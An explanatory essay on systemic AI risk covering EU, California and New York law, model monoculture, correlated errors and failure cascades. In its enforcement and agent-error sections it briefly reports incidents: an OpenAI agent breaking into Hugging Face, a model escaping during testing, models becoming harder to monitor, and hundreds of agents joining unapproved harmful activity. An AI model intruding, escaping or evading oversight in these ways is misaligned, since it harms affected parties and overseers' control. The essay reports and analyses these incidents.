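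They also say that the Code recognises hallucinations as a potential systemic risk. The Code only lists a tendency to hallucinate among the possible sources of systemic risk, so a provider could note the tendency and still find no systemic risk.

The Digital Omnibus makes it easier for providers of AI models to look for bias. The text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute allows them to process sensitive personal data in exceptional cases, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but doesn't oblige them to do so. Another part of the AI Act requires certain deployers of high-risk AI systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using them. This duty begins on 2 December 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Like the platforms under the Digital Services Act, each deployer will assess only its own use.

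### Three readings of "specific to"

The scope of the definition depends mostly on what "specific to" means. Hacker and colleagues distinguish three readings, which lead to different results for the same risks.

| What must be specific | Help with biological weapons | Discrimination at scale | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kind of risk, which only the most advanced models pose | Excluded if older models give any help | Excluded | Excluded |
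| The level of risk, which is significantly higher in the most advanced models | Included if the extra help is significant | Disputed | Included only if total harm rises although errors become rarer |
| A capability that the most advanced models have, even if others share it | Included | Included | Included |

The AI Act can hardly require a systemic risk to be an entirely new kind of risk, because that would exclude some of its own examples. Recital 110, as summarised in the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), mentions lower barriers to chemical and biological weapons, problems of control, and harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale. Older models can already produce biased text and disinformation, so the risks of discrimination and disinformation are not new.

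If any capability of the most advanced models counted as high-impact, writing fluent text would count, and almost every language model could qualify. Article 51 would then have no reason to refer to benchmarks and compute. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a definition this open, but they concede that the Code and the Commission's guidelines support a narrower one.

Hacker and colleagues conclude that the level of risk is what has to be specific. This fits Article 3(2), which defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. By this definition, a newer model can pose a higher risk than an older one even if it makes fewer errors. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found hallucination rates of 40 percent for GPT-3.5 and 29 percent for GPT-4. Suppose that people act on one in ten of the older model's false answers but on one in four of the newer model's,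 because the newer one writes more convincingly. Out of 100 answers, the older model would mislead people 4 times and the newer one about 7 times. These shares are invented, and a provider would have to measure the real ones to know whether the risk had risen.

The evidence on discrimination is mixed. Some training methods reduce open bias in larger models, while hidden bias seems to grow with size in the Llama and GPT families. Hacker and colleagues still count large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk under the Act, partly because the most advanced models are used more widely and trusted more. That argument is largely about reach, but the Act requires the risk to be specific to capabilities. A provider that compared only its model's capabilities with those of older models could reasonably conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk.

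This reading also has the strange consequence that a high risk doesn't count as systemic if all models pose it equally, because it isn't specific to the best ones. A model can also lose its systemic status when competitors overtake it, even if its customers and faults stay the same. Hacker and colleagues call this the moving target problem.

### Two readings of "Union market"

The condition about the market could be read narrowly, as requiring an economic effect. The Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise rules for its internal market, and it grew out of product safety law. Hacker and colleagues favour a broader reading, in which the Union market is a legal order with fundamental rights as part of its structure, so serious damage to those rights would be damage to the market.

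The two readings often lead to the same result. Biased hiring keeps people out of jobs they would do well, and biased credit scoring keeps loans from borrowers who would repay them, so discrimination has an economic cost on either reading. The readings would give different results if, for example, a model persuaded many people not to vote in a close election, which could change who governs a country without visibly affecting trade.

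Under the definition, the market impact may be due to negative effects on fundamental rights. Hacker and colleagues admit that this is inconclusive, because someone still has to show an impact on the market. Palumbo expects little practical difference, since the Digital Services Act rests on the same treaty article and has no such condition. One could also argue that legislators must have meant something by adding the condition to the AI Act after leaving it out of the Digital Services Act. But the Code requires providers to assess the risk of harmful manipulation partly because it could undermine democratic processes, and it doesn't require an estimate of lost trade, so the broader reading seems more likely to prevail.

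### The case for a narrow definition

A narrow definition gives a company a duty it can carry out. OpenAI can test whether its newest model helps a novice make a pathogen, and it can delay the release if it does. It can't test in advance whether ten years of chatbot use will weaken public debate, which depends mostly on things outside its control. A regulator can also check a test result more easily than a prediction about society.

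Limited staffing is another reason to keep the duties narrow. The chairs of the safety chapter wanted the Commission to clarify that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier. They also asked for an AI safety unit of 100 people. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people as enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If it also had to examine hundreds of smaller models for every kind of social harm, it would have less time for models that might help someone build a weapon.

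The Code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks where the scientific data do not yet allow a full assessment. People know least about the newest models. Some of the harms on the mandatory list, such as an engineered pandemic, could kill many people before anyone could react, so waiting for proof would be a poor policy.

Hacker and colleagues counter that less advanced models have already caused harm. Image generators well behind the frontier have produced fake nude pictures of real people, and old AI systems in banks fail repeatedly because of flaws that have built up in their software. They accept that there are good reasons for limiting the duties to a few providers, such as sparing small companies and concentrating enforcement, but they object that the Act presents this limit as part of what systemic risk is.

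Carey's main objections are that the Act lets the companies that pose systemic risk decide much of what the term covers, and that it assesses this risk in models, although people mostly encounter models inside finished systems. A system that turns a model's weakness into widespread harm can escape close oversight if its use isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

The narrow version is defensible as a list of duties for a few companies, but it is much weaker as a definition of systemic risk because it excludes harms for reasons unrelated to their size or how they spread. It would exclude the twenty lenders whose sound credit-scoring systems all cut lending in the same week, even if those cuts caused a recession.

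### Counting users

One way to widen the scope is to use a model's reach, or number of users, as a criterion. A 2025 report for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, led by Paul Röttger and Dirk Hovy, proposed this. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* summarises the argument that when millions of people use a biased or misleading model every day, small effects can add up until they change what the public believes, even if the model is not advanced.

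Röttger, Hovy and their co-authors define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Under their proposal, providers would report every month how many users they have, including people who use the model through other software, via a programming interface. The AI Office would add up the figures. Providers with a few thousand users would not have to report, while models that reach millions could face additional oversight. Most companies already collect these numbers.

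The report acknowledges that more providers would fall under the rules and that regulators would need to learn how to monitor bias and misinformation. Its definition of reach also misses some of the people most affected. If a bank uses a model to assess a million loan applications, the definition would count the perhaps fifty employees who interact with the model but not the applicants, who never do.

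The European Commission can already consider the number of users when deciding whether to designate a model as having systemic risk. But Article 55 requires the provider to assess systemic risks, which the Act defines as specific to high-impact capabilities. A company whose ordinary model was designated only for its popularity could answer that the model poses no such risks. For reach to matter much, the definition would probably have to change.

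### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and imposing fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

In July, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that acts on its own over many steps, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 24 August, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. In September, a Commission spokesman said the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases.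 *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this threat as new in connection with specific incidents.

By October the Commission was looking into incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a company could argue that the Act did not apply to an unreleased model when it escaped. But Article 55 covers risks from the development of models with systemic risk, and signatories of the Code promise to assess their models throughout development. The exclusion would cause the most trouble if a company used a powerful model internally and never sold it.

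Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more details about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. An open letter that Uuk summarises urged EU leaders to let the Commission go further if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market. The signatories, who included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, also wanted the EU to verify what providers declare about their own models.

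At that point the Commission was still gathering information. It may get more time under a draft rule from October. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that any of six kinds of investigative step would restart the five-year limit for fines, up to a maximum of ten years. The incidents involve loss of control and cyberattacks, which are both on the mandatory list, and the provider is known in each case. They will therefore reveal little about how the Commission would treat harm that many providers cause together.

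### "A single incident" in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars have the heaviest duties, which include publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

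The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. One is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and the other is more than a billion dollars in damage to property or loss of it, "arising from a single incident". In that incident the model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
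- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The phrase "arising from a single incident" most likely applies to deaths and injuries as well as property damage. Grammatically, it could apply to property damage alone. But the list of acts depends on the same phrase, so the law would then cover more than 50 deaths from any cause to which a model contributed, which the legislature is very unlikely to have intended.

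The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least a billion dollars in damages. The harm did not have to come from a single incident. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. The amended version, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's definition and appears to include its single-incident condition.

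The difference would matter if an AI agent, acting alone, stole 2,000 dollars from each of 600,000 bank accounts over a year, for a total of 1.2 billion dollars. Under New York's original wording, the thefts could have counted together. In California, a court would first have to decide whether a year of thefts is one "incident", which the statute does not define. A chain reaction fits California's wording more easily. If one cyberattack on a software supplier shuts down hundreds of hospitals and more than 50 patients die, the deaths arise from a single incident even though they happen in many places.

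Deleting the phrase would still leave most accumulated harm uncovered, because both states' laws also cover only certain kinds of model conduct. New York's original text required the harm to involve a weapon of mass destruction or conduct that would be a serious crime if a human committed it. The twenty lenders would commit no crime, however large the losses. Both laws omit discrimination and the erosion of public trust for the same reason, and neither has an equivalent of harmful manipulation, a risk the EU requires providers to assess.

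The EU definition does not require a single incident, and damage to "society as a whole" can build up over years. An accumulated harm that California excludes could therefore qualify in the EU, but only if the most advanced models make it significantly worse than older models do.

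## Shared models and correlated failure

The EU, California and New York rules for frontier models mostly concern what a single model can do, but some harms depend more on how many institutions rely on it. Common exposure means that many institutions depend on the same thing, so one fault hits all of them at once. A field is a monoculture when its institutions make all or most of their decisions with the same or very similar models. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop of identical plants. A model can cause widespread harm just by giving the same wrong answer everywhere, even if the fault doesn't spread between institutions and no shared service goes down.

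### Sixty failures on one day

If a hundred hospitals each use an AI system to sort emergency patients by urgency, and each system fails on 1 percent of days, an average of one system fails per day. If the failures are independent, ten or more systems fail on the same day about once in 36,000 years.

If sixty of the hospitals instead share a model that also fails on 1 percent of days, and the other forty keep their separate systems, the expected number of failures is still one a day (60 × 0.01 + 40 × 0.01). But on one day in a hundred, or three to four times a year, all sixty hospitals fail together. The standard deviation of the daily number of failures rises from about 1 to about 6. An inspector who checked each hospital separately would find the same 1 percent failure rate in both cases.

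The shared model is no worse on the other 99 days in a hundred, when an average of only 0.4 hospitals fail. Common exposure does extra damage only if the harm grows faster than the number of failures, as it does here. Neighbouring hospitals can take the patients of one failed hospital, but they may not have room for the patients of sixty.

### Why more models help less than expected

Models can also fail together without being identical. Suppose that n models make errors with the same variance σ², a measure of how widely the errors are spread, and that every pair of models has the same correlation ρ. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they always move together. The variance of the average error is then

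σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ²

The variance of the sum of the n models' errors is made up of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, which simplifies to ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n. As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so the variance approaches ρσ² but never falls below it. If σ² is 1 and ρ is 0.4, the variance is 0.46 with ten models and 0.406 with a hundred. With a hundred independent models, it would be 0.01.

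By the same formula, a group of n models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent models, a number that can never exceed 1/ρ. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent models. Their majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

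### A better algorithm that leaves both firms worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can make decisions worse even on normal days, so the risk of a rare disaster does not always come with better everyday decisions.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that ranks them more accurately. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest candidate on its list still available. If both rank for themselves, their errors are independent, but if both use the algorithm, they get the same list.

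The result requires two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking, because the rival then leaves better people behind. Under these conditions, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer to use whatever the other does. Yet both firms would hire better people on average if neither used it.

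To see why, suppose that the rival uses the algorithm. If the algorithm is no more accurate than the firm's own ranking, the firm does better to rank for itself, because its own choice from the remaining candidates is better on average than the second name on the algorithm's list. If the algorithm is almost perfect, the firm does better to use it. At some accuracy in between, the firm does equally well either way. Both firms would do better at that accuracy if neither used the algorithm, because each would then be ranking for itself against a less accurate rival. If the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, both firms strictly prefer to use it, but they are still worse off than if neither did.

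An invented example illustrates the size of the loss. Three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1. Each pair in the wrong order halves a ranking's probability when a firm ranks for itself, and multiplies it by 0.46 when the algorithm ranks. The firm therefore puts the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm 60 percent. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

| The firm's choice | Rival ranks for itself | Rival uses the algorithm |
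|---|---|---|
| Rank for itself | 2.241 | 2.229 |
| Use the algorithm | 2.277 | 2.236 |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms use it and get 2.236 each. If neither used it, they would get 2.241 each. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

The loss in this example is only about a quarter of one percent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper bound on how much welfare a related hiring market can lose and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave. "Welfare" in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model is the quality of the people the firms hire, so the result doesn't measure harm to the candidates they reject.

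### Whether different models make the same mistakes

A market with several providers would be safer if their models failed on different questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using three datasets and more than 350 models.

On Helm, a Stanford University leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Each question has three wrong options, so random wrong answers would have matched 33 percent of the time. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. When two of these models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

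For the third dataset, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and rated a quarter of these 1,800 pairs by hand. They measured a model's error as the gap between its rating and the human one. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies and architectures. A hospital that buys the two best models to check each other may therefore get less protection than it expects. Shared errors also distort tests in which one model grades another, because the grader marks mistakes it shares as correct and so overrates weaker models.

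Studies from 2026 find the same pattern in newer models, though they measure it differently. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 5.2 percent of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the 2.3 percent that Chen predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. The 5.2 percent represents only 17 problems, so a few mistakes in the answer key would change it noticeably.

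Chen also proved that the correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models are tested on four kinds of question in equal numbers. All three fail on the first kind, and a different model fails alone on each of the other three. Each model is then wrong on half the questions, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, just as if their errors were independent. But all three fail together on a quarter of the questions, twice as often as three independent models would.

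The format of a test also affects how often all the models fail on the same question. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without answer options, all the models failed on 12.7 percent of them, far more than when the same questions were multiple choice. With four options and dozens of models, at least one is likely to guess correctly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which used multiple choice, models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average.

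Common exposure can also arise inside one organisation. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that AI agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group. If the agents run on similar models, the same input can mislead all of them, which Reid and colleagues call monoculture collapse. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) cite the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, where hundreds of agents took part in harmful activity that no operator had approved and few refused.

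### The choice of baseline

How remarkable these figures are depends on the comparison. The chance rates of 33 and 13 percent assume that all wrong answers are equally likely to be chosen. But some questions are hard, and even unrelated models will tend to fail on them together. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both leaderboards with a statistical model that accounts for question difficulty. The excess correlation shrank considerably, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

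Jo and colleagues do not rule out a monoculture. They have to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so if the models are all alike, any question they all miss looks hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, they found almost no excess correlation, but it appeared as they added other companies' models. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any correlation.

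Jo and colleagues can't tell whether the models on HELM are fairly independent or so similar that the method fails to detect the similarity. The evidence is clearer for the Hugging Face leaderboard, where models cluster more by maker and model family than by skill, so they conclude that some monoculture remains.

When twenty employers wrongly reject the same applicant, the cause may be a flaw their models share or an application that was hard to judge. The harm to the applicant is much the same either way, but switching to different models would help only if the cause is a shared flaw.

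### Whether the errors reach people

People could supply some of the diversity that models lack, unless they copy the models. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for such copying on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. Spiro first had three older models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, answer 568 of its questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

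Spiro then examined 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards both the models' answers and the truth. After allowing for the movement towards the truth, Spiro found no statistically significant effect from the models.

This is weak evidence that the errors don't spread to people, because the study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The crowd was also much more accurate than these models and had little reason to copy them. People with less experience, or with better models, might behave differently.

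Spiro also found that the models' errors varied by topic in much the same way as human errors had before ChatGPT. The comparison covers only five topics, but it suggests that the models learned some of their biases from people. If so, human reviewers may miss some of the same mistakes even without consulting a model.

### Rejection by every employer

Systemic exclusion in hiring means that every employer a person applies to rejects them. Kim and colleagues used their résumé data to simulate 20 firms that ranked the same applicants for the same job, each with a randomly chosen model, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of the applicants got no interviews. If the firms had decided independently, the share would have been 0.75^20, or about 0.3 percent. If all the firms had used one model, it would have been 75 percent, because they would have interviewed the same people.

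The gap between 20 and 0.3 percent overstates the harm, because the independent case assumes that each firm picks at random. Some applicants are unsuited to a job, so twenty good human recruiters would reject many of the same people.

*Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports a similar tension. Models that had gone through post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model's behaviour, were better at choosing qualified applicants than base models, which had not. But the share of applicants rejected everywhere was also higher with post-trained models, at 17.3 percent against 5.6 percent, and ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 percent across demographic groups. Before language models, discrimination varied widely between firms, so an applicant treated unfairly by one employer had a reasonable chance with the next.

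*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examines real job applications assessed by pymetrics, a supplier of hiring algorithms. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4 percent were rejected from all ten, even when different pymetrics models assessed them. An applicant would need to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. In an earlier study, researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms and found that the pattern of rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce. The pymetrics figures cover only one supplier, but they are stronger evidence than a simulation.

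### The defence of monoculture

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that such figures do not show that monoculture leaves more people without work. Raghavan had earlier helped make the case against monoculture as a co-author of the 2021 paper on the two firms.

If a hundred candidates compete for ninety jobs, ten go without, whichever algorithms the firms use. Under monoculture, a candidate whom the first firm ranks second can still get a job at the next firm, because the top candidate is no longer available. Hedden and Raghavan accept that an interview may have some benefit in itself, such as practice, but think it usually matters little unless it changes who gets the job.

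Their example has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that hire one person each. If the firms share an algorithm, there are six possible rankings, and C is not hired in the two that put C last. If each firm has its own algorithm, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings. C is not hired in 12 of them, where either the first firm hires A and the second prefers B to C, or the first hires B and the second prefers A to C. If all rankings are equally likely, C's chance of not being hired is one third in both cases.

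A shared algorithm and separate algorithms may exclude different people. If every available algorithm ranks some group last, but not always the same one, a shared algorithm is certain to exclude a whole group, while separate algorithms with different biases may not. But separate algorithms can also exclude a group that none of them ranks last. Hedden and Raghavan therefore see no general reason to expect monoculture to exclude groups more often, and they add that discrimination may be easier to find in one algorithm than in many.

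Kim and colleagues found some support for this defence when they gave each simulated firm one job to fill. Applicants who got a job were more likely to get one they wanted if all the firms used the same model. Sending thirty applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chances when firms shared a model, but raised them about sevenfold when firms chose at random. Monoculture therefore gave less of an advantage to people with the time to apply everywhere.

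The argument is convincing for jobs and university places, as long as their number is fixed. It is weaker if a shared judgement can change the number. When the twenty lenders in the earlier example all cut credit in the same week, fewer people got loans in total. A benefits office that wrongly rejects a claim doesn't usually give the money to the next person in the queue. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to later research. Their models also cover ordinary operation, not a day on which sixty hospitals fail together.

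Two of the objections they examine are partly valid. One is that monoculture loses information, because separate algorithms together draw on more independent judgements about the candidates. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, separate algorithms led to better hires than one shared algorithm of the same quality.

The other is that monoculture explores less. Suppose the first few people hired from an unfamiliar college happen to do badly. A shared algorithm may then stop recommending the college's graduates to anyone, and nobody will find out whether the early results were bad luck. Hedden and Raghavan proved that, in a simple choice between two options, monoculture is more likely to miss the better one in the long run. In hiring, firms can't all employ the same favourite, so they have to try other people, but separate algorithms still did better in the simulations.

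As a remedy, Hedden and Raghavan propose combining many algorithms into one. In their simulations, a shared algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates produced better hires than the separate algorithms did. They concede that this may be impractical, since someone would first have to build and run all the separate algorithms.

Their simulations also assume that the separate estimates have independent errors, which is unrealistic for current language models. For 98.4 percent of the questions in the test on Colombian law, at least one model answered correctly, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3 percent, less than the 90.5 percent of the best single model. Choosing models that differ from each other can help a little. Tieman and Markou estimated how similarly two models produce text by measuring how well their answers compress together. Groups of five chosen for their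 differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers under majority vote than other equally capable groups.

### Correlated failure under EU law

Models that each pass their own accuracy tests can still fail together. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes a small group of qualified people missing from a shared set of training data. Any number of models trained on that data can be accurate overall but all reject the same member of the group. Retraining on the same data helps if the error came from chance in the training process, but if the data caused it, developers generally need more data.

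The EU's AI Act is most likely to cover such a failure if many institutions use one very advanced model. But the Act may not apply if older models have the same blind spot, because the risk would not be specific to high-impact capabilities.

The finding that more accurate models make more similar errors could help to meet this condition, since it suggests that correlated failure grows with capability. A provider could reply that better models also make fewer errors. Suppose that two older models are both wrong on 20 percent of cases and give the same wrong answer in 40 percent of those, while two newer models are both wrong on 5 percent and give the same wrong answer in 80 percent of those. The share of all cases in which both models give the same wrong answer falls from 8 to 4 percent, even though their errors have become more alike.

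If the institutions use similar models from several providers, the AI Act is much less likely to help, because each provider could truthfully report that its own model had passed. The Digital Services Act has the same gap for platforms, and it doesn't apply to a bank's credit model. Neither law requires anyone to test whether different companies' systems fail on the same inputs.

Such a test would take fairly little work. Kim and colleagues point out that leaderboards already test many models on the same questions, so the data for measuring shared errors exist. A regulator would have to decide in advance which models to include and how to adjust for question difficulty, because Jo and colleagues' results imply that a provider that made these choices itself could make much of the measured correlation disappear.

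## Failures that spread from one system to another

In a cascade, which Kaufman and Scott called a chain reaction, one failure causes others, so an institution can fail even if its own systems are sound and it shares no supplier with the institution that failed first. This differs from a shared fault, where hospitals that use the same faulty model can fail on the same day without affecting one another.

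### Telling a cascade from a common shock

Suppose three banks stop making payments on the same morning. If all three use the same fraud-detection model, and an update makes it block every transaction, they have suffered a common shock. If the update hit only the first bank, and the other two ran short of cash because its payments never arrived, the result is a cascade. The two failures would look the same to customers but need different remedies. Using three different models would have protected two of the banks from the common shock. It would not have stopped the cascade, but larger cash reserves would have helped.

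If systems at two banks fail at the same time, one failure didn't necessarily cause the other. The same is true if one fails after the other, because the banks may have installed the same bad update at different times. To show that the first failure caused the second, an investigator needs to find a path by which it reached the second bank, and a reason to think the second bank's system would otherwise have kept working.

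Contagion is difficult to distinguish from a hidden common factor with the data that supervisors usually have. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two Federal Reserve System economists writing in their own names, notes that total losses look much the same in both cases. It adds a third possibility, that AI agents react to each other's behaviour. Separating the three would require deliberately varying the connections between agents, for instance by changing which agents may contact each other and checking whether they still fail together.

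Their examples also show that the mix of common shocks and failures that spread between systems depends on the setting. Hospital assistants that sort patients with the same clinical model hardly affect each other, so a bad update would be almost purely a common shock. Programming agents that share passwords and code can also suffer a common shock, but an intruder who takes over one may be able to reach the rest.

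### The arithmetic of a cascade

Let R be the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. One initial failure causes R others, which cause R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total T is finite. It consists of the first failure plus R new ones, each of which starts a cascade of the same expected size, so T = 1 + RT. Solving for T gives

T = 1/(1 − R)

The expected total is 2 failures when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9, and 100 when R is 0.99. A small increase in R therefore matters much more when R is already near 1. Raising R from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a failure to the expected total, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 90.

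When R, the average number of further failures each failure causes, is above 1, each round is on average larger than the last, and the failures can spread through the whole system. At R = 2, one initial failure would lead to a total of 2,047 after ten rounds, if there were that many institutions to fail. A large cascade is still not certain, because the first failure may cause no others.

R is roughly the number of connections multiplied by the chance that a failure passes along each one. A firm with 20 trading partners and a 4 percent chance of bringing down each has an R of 0.8. With 30 partners and the same 4 percent chance, its R is 1.2. A system can cross the threshold of 1 just by becoming more connected.

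The average can hide large differences between firms, though. If 95 firms in a hundred would cause no further failures and the other five would cause ten each, R is 0.5, but the failure of any one of those five would bring down at least eleven firms, including itself.

A cascade can also multiply a common shock. Suppose a shared model causes ten banks to fail at once, and each failure causes an average of 0.5 more (R = 0.5). The expected total is about twenty failures, provided the banking system has many more banks than that. Contagion accounts for ten of the twenty, so a supervisor who blamed them all on the model would overestimate what changing the model could achieve.

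### The Flash Crash of 2010

This arithmetic leaves out time, yet people can interrupt a slow cascade much more easily than a fast one. The sociologist Charles Perrow called systems "tightly coupled" when their parts are linked so closely that trouble in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. An example occurred in US financial markets on 6 May 2010. The two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the events in a joint report that September.

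1. At 2:32 in the afternoon, on a day when markets were already nervous about Greek debt, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. Its program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. They don't like to hold large positions, so they soon began to sell them again, often to one another.
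3. This trading increased the volume. The fund's program responded by selling faster, although the volume came largely from traders passing the same contracts back and forth. In one stretch of 14 seconds, high-frequency traders accounted for about half of all trading but added only some 200 contracts to their holdings.
4. The price of the contracts fell by more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes. Traders who profit from price gaps between markets bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which carried the fall into the stock market.
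5. Many automated systems in the stock market paused because prices were moving so fast. With few buyers left, some shares of large companies changed hands for a penny, and others for 100,000 dollars.
6. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange automatically stopped trading for five seconds. Buyers came back, and prices began to recover. By three o'clock most shares were again trading near their earlier prices.

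The fund's program did what its users had told it to do, and the others mostly did too. The damage came from how the programs responded to each other. A pause of only five seconds helped break the spiral, because five seconds is a long time for these programs.

The cause is still in dispute. The exchange argued that the fund's orders were too small a part of the trading to explain the crash. In 2015, US authorities accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to it by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation the next year. The crash was also partly a common shock, since many systems paused in response to the same price movements. It is evidence about fast automated trading in general, but the programs followed fairly simple rules and had little in common with today's language models.

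### Errors that pass between AI agents

AI agents increasingly work in groups, where one agent's answer becomes part of the next agent's instructions. An early mistake could grow as it passes from agent to agent, or a later agent could catch it. Two experiments from 2026 suggest that later agents correct early mistakes more than they amplify them, at least when they have something to check the mistakes against.

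Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 chains of language models, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics ranging from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent after the first saw the original question and all previous answers before writing its own. The researchers split each answer into single factual claims, compared these with reference facts, and also had a language model judge them. They used the results to calculate a hallucination score from 0 (best) to 1.

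The average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last in the three-agent chains, and from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains. Of the claims the researchers followed from one agent to the next, 35.2 percent were corrected, 19.4 percent became less wrong, 21.3 percent remained false, and 7.3 percent got worse.

The correction also lowered factual accuracy in the three-agent chains, from 0.789 to 0.769, because the agents sometimes removed or spoiled true statements along with false ones. About 11 percent of the claims disappeared. An answer can avoid errors by saying less, so a lower hallucination score does not necessarily mean a better answer.

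Part of the improvement may also be due to a different model and not to correction. The first agents' average score is identical to GPT-5.3's, and the third agents' is identical to Llama 3's, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first in the main experiment and Llama 3 always went last. Jamshidi and colleagues also ran a comparison in which they changed the order. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.418 when it went first and 0.326 or 0.338 when it went last, depending on the order of the other two. Some of the correction therefore seems to be real, but the effect is smaller than in the headline figures.

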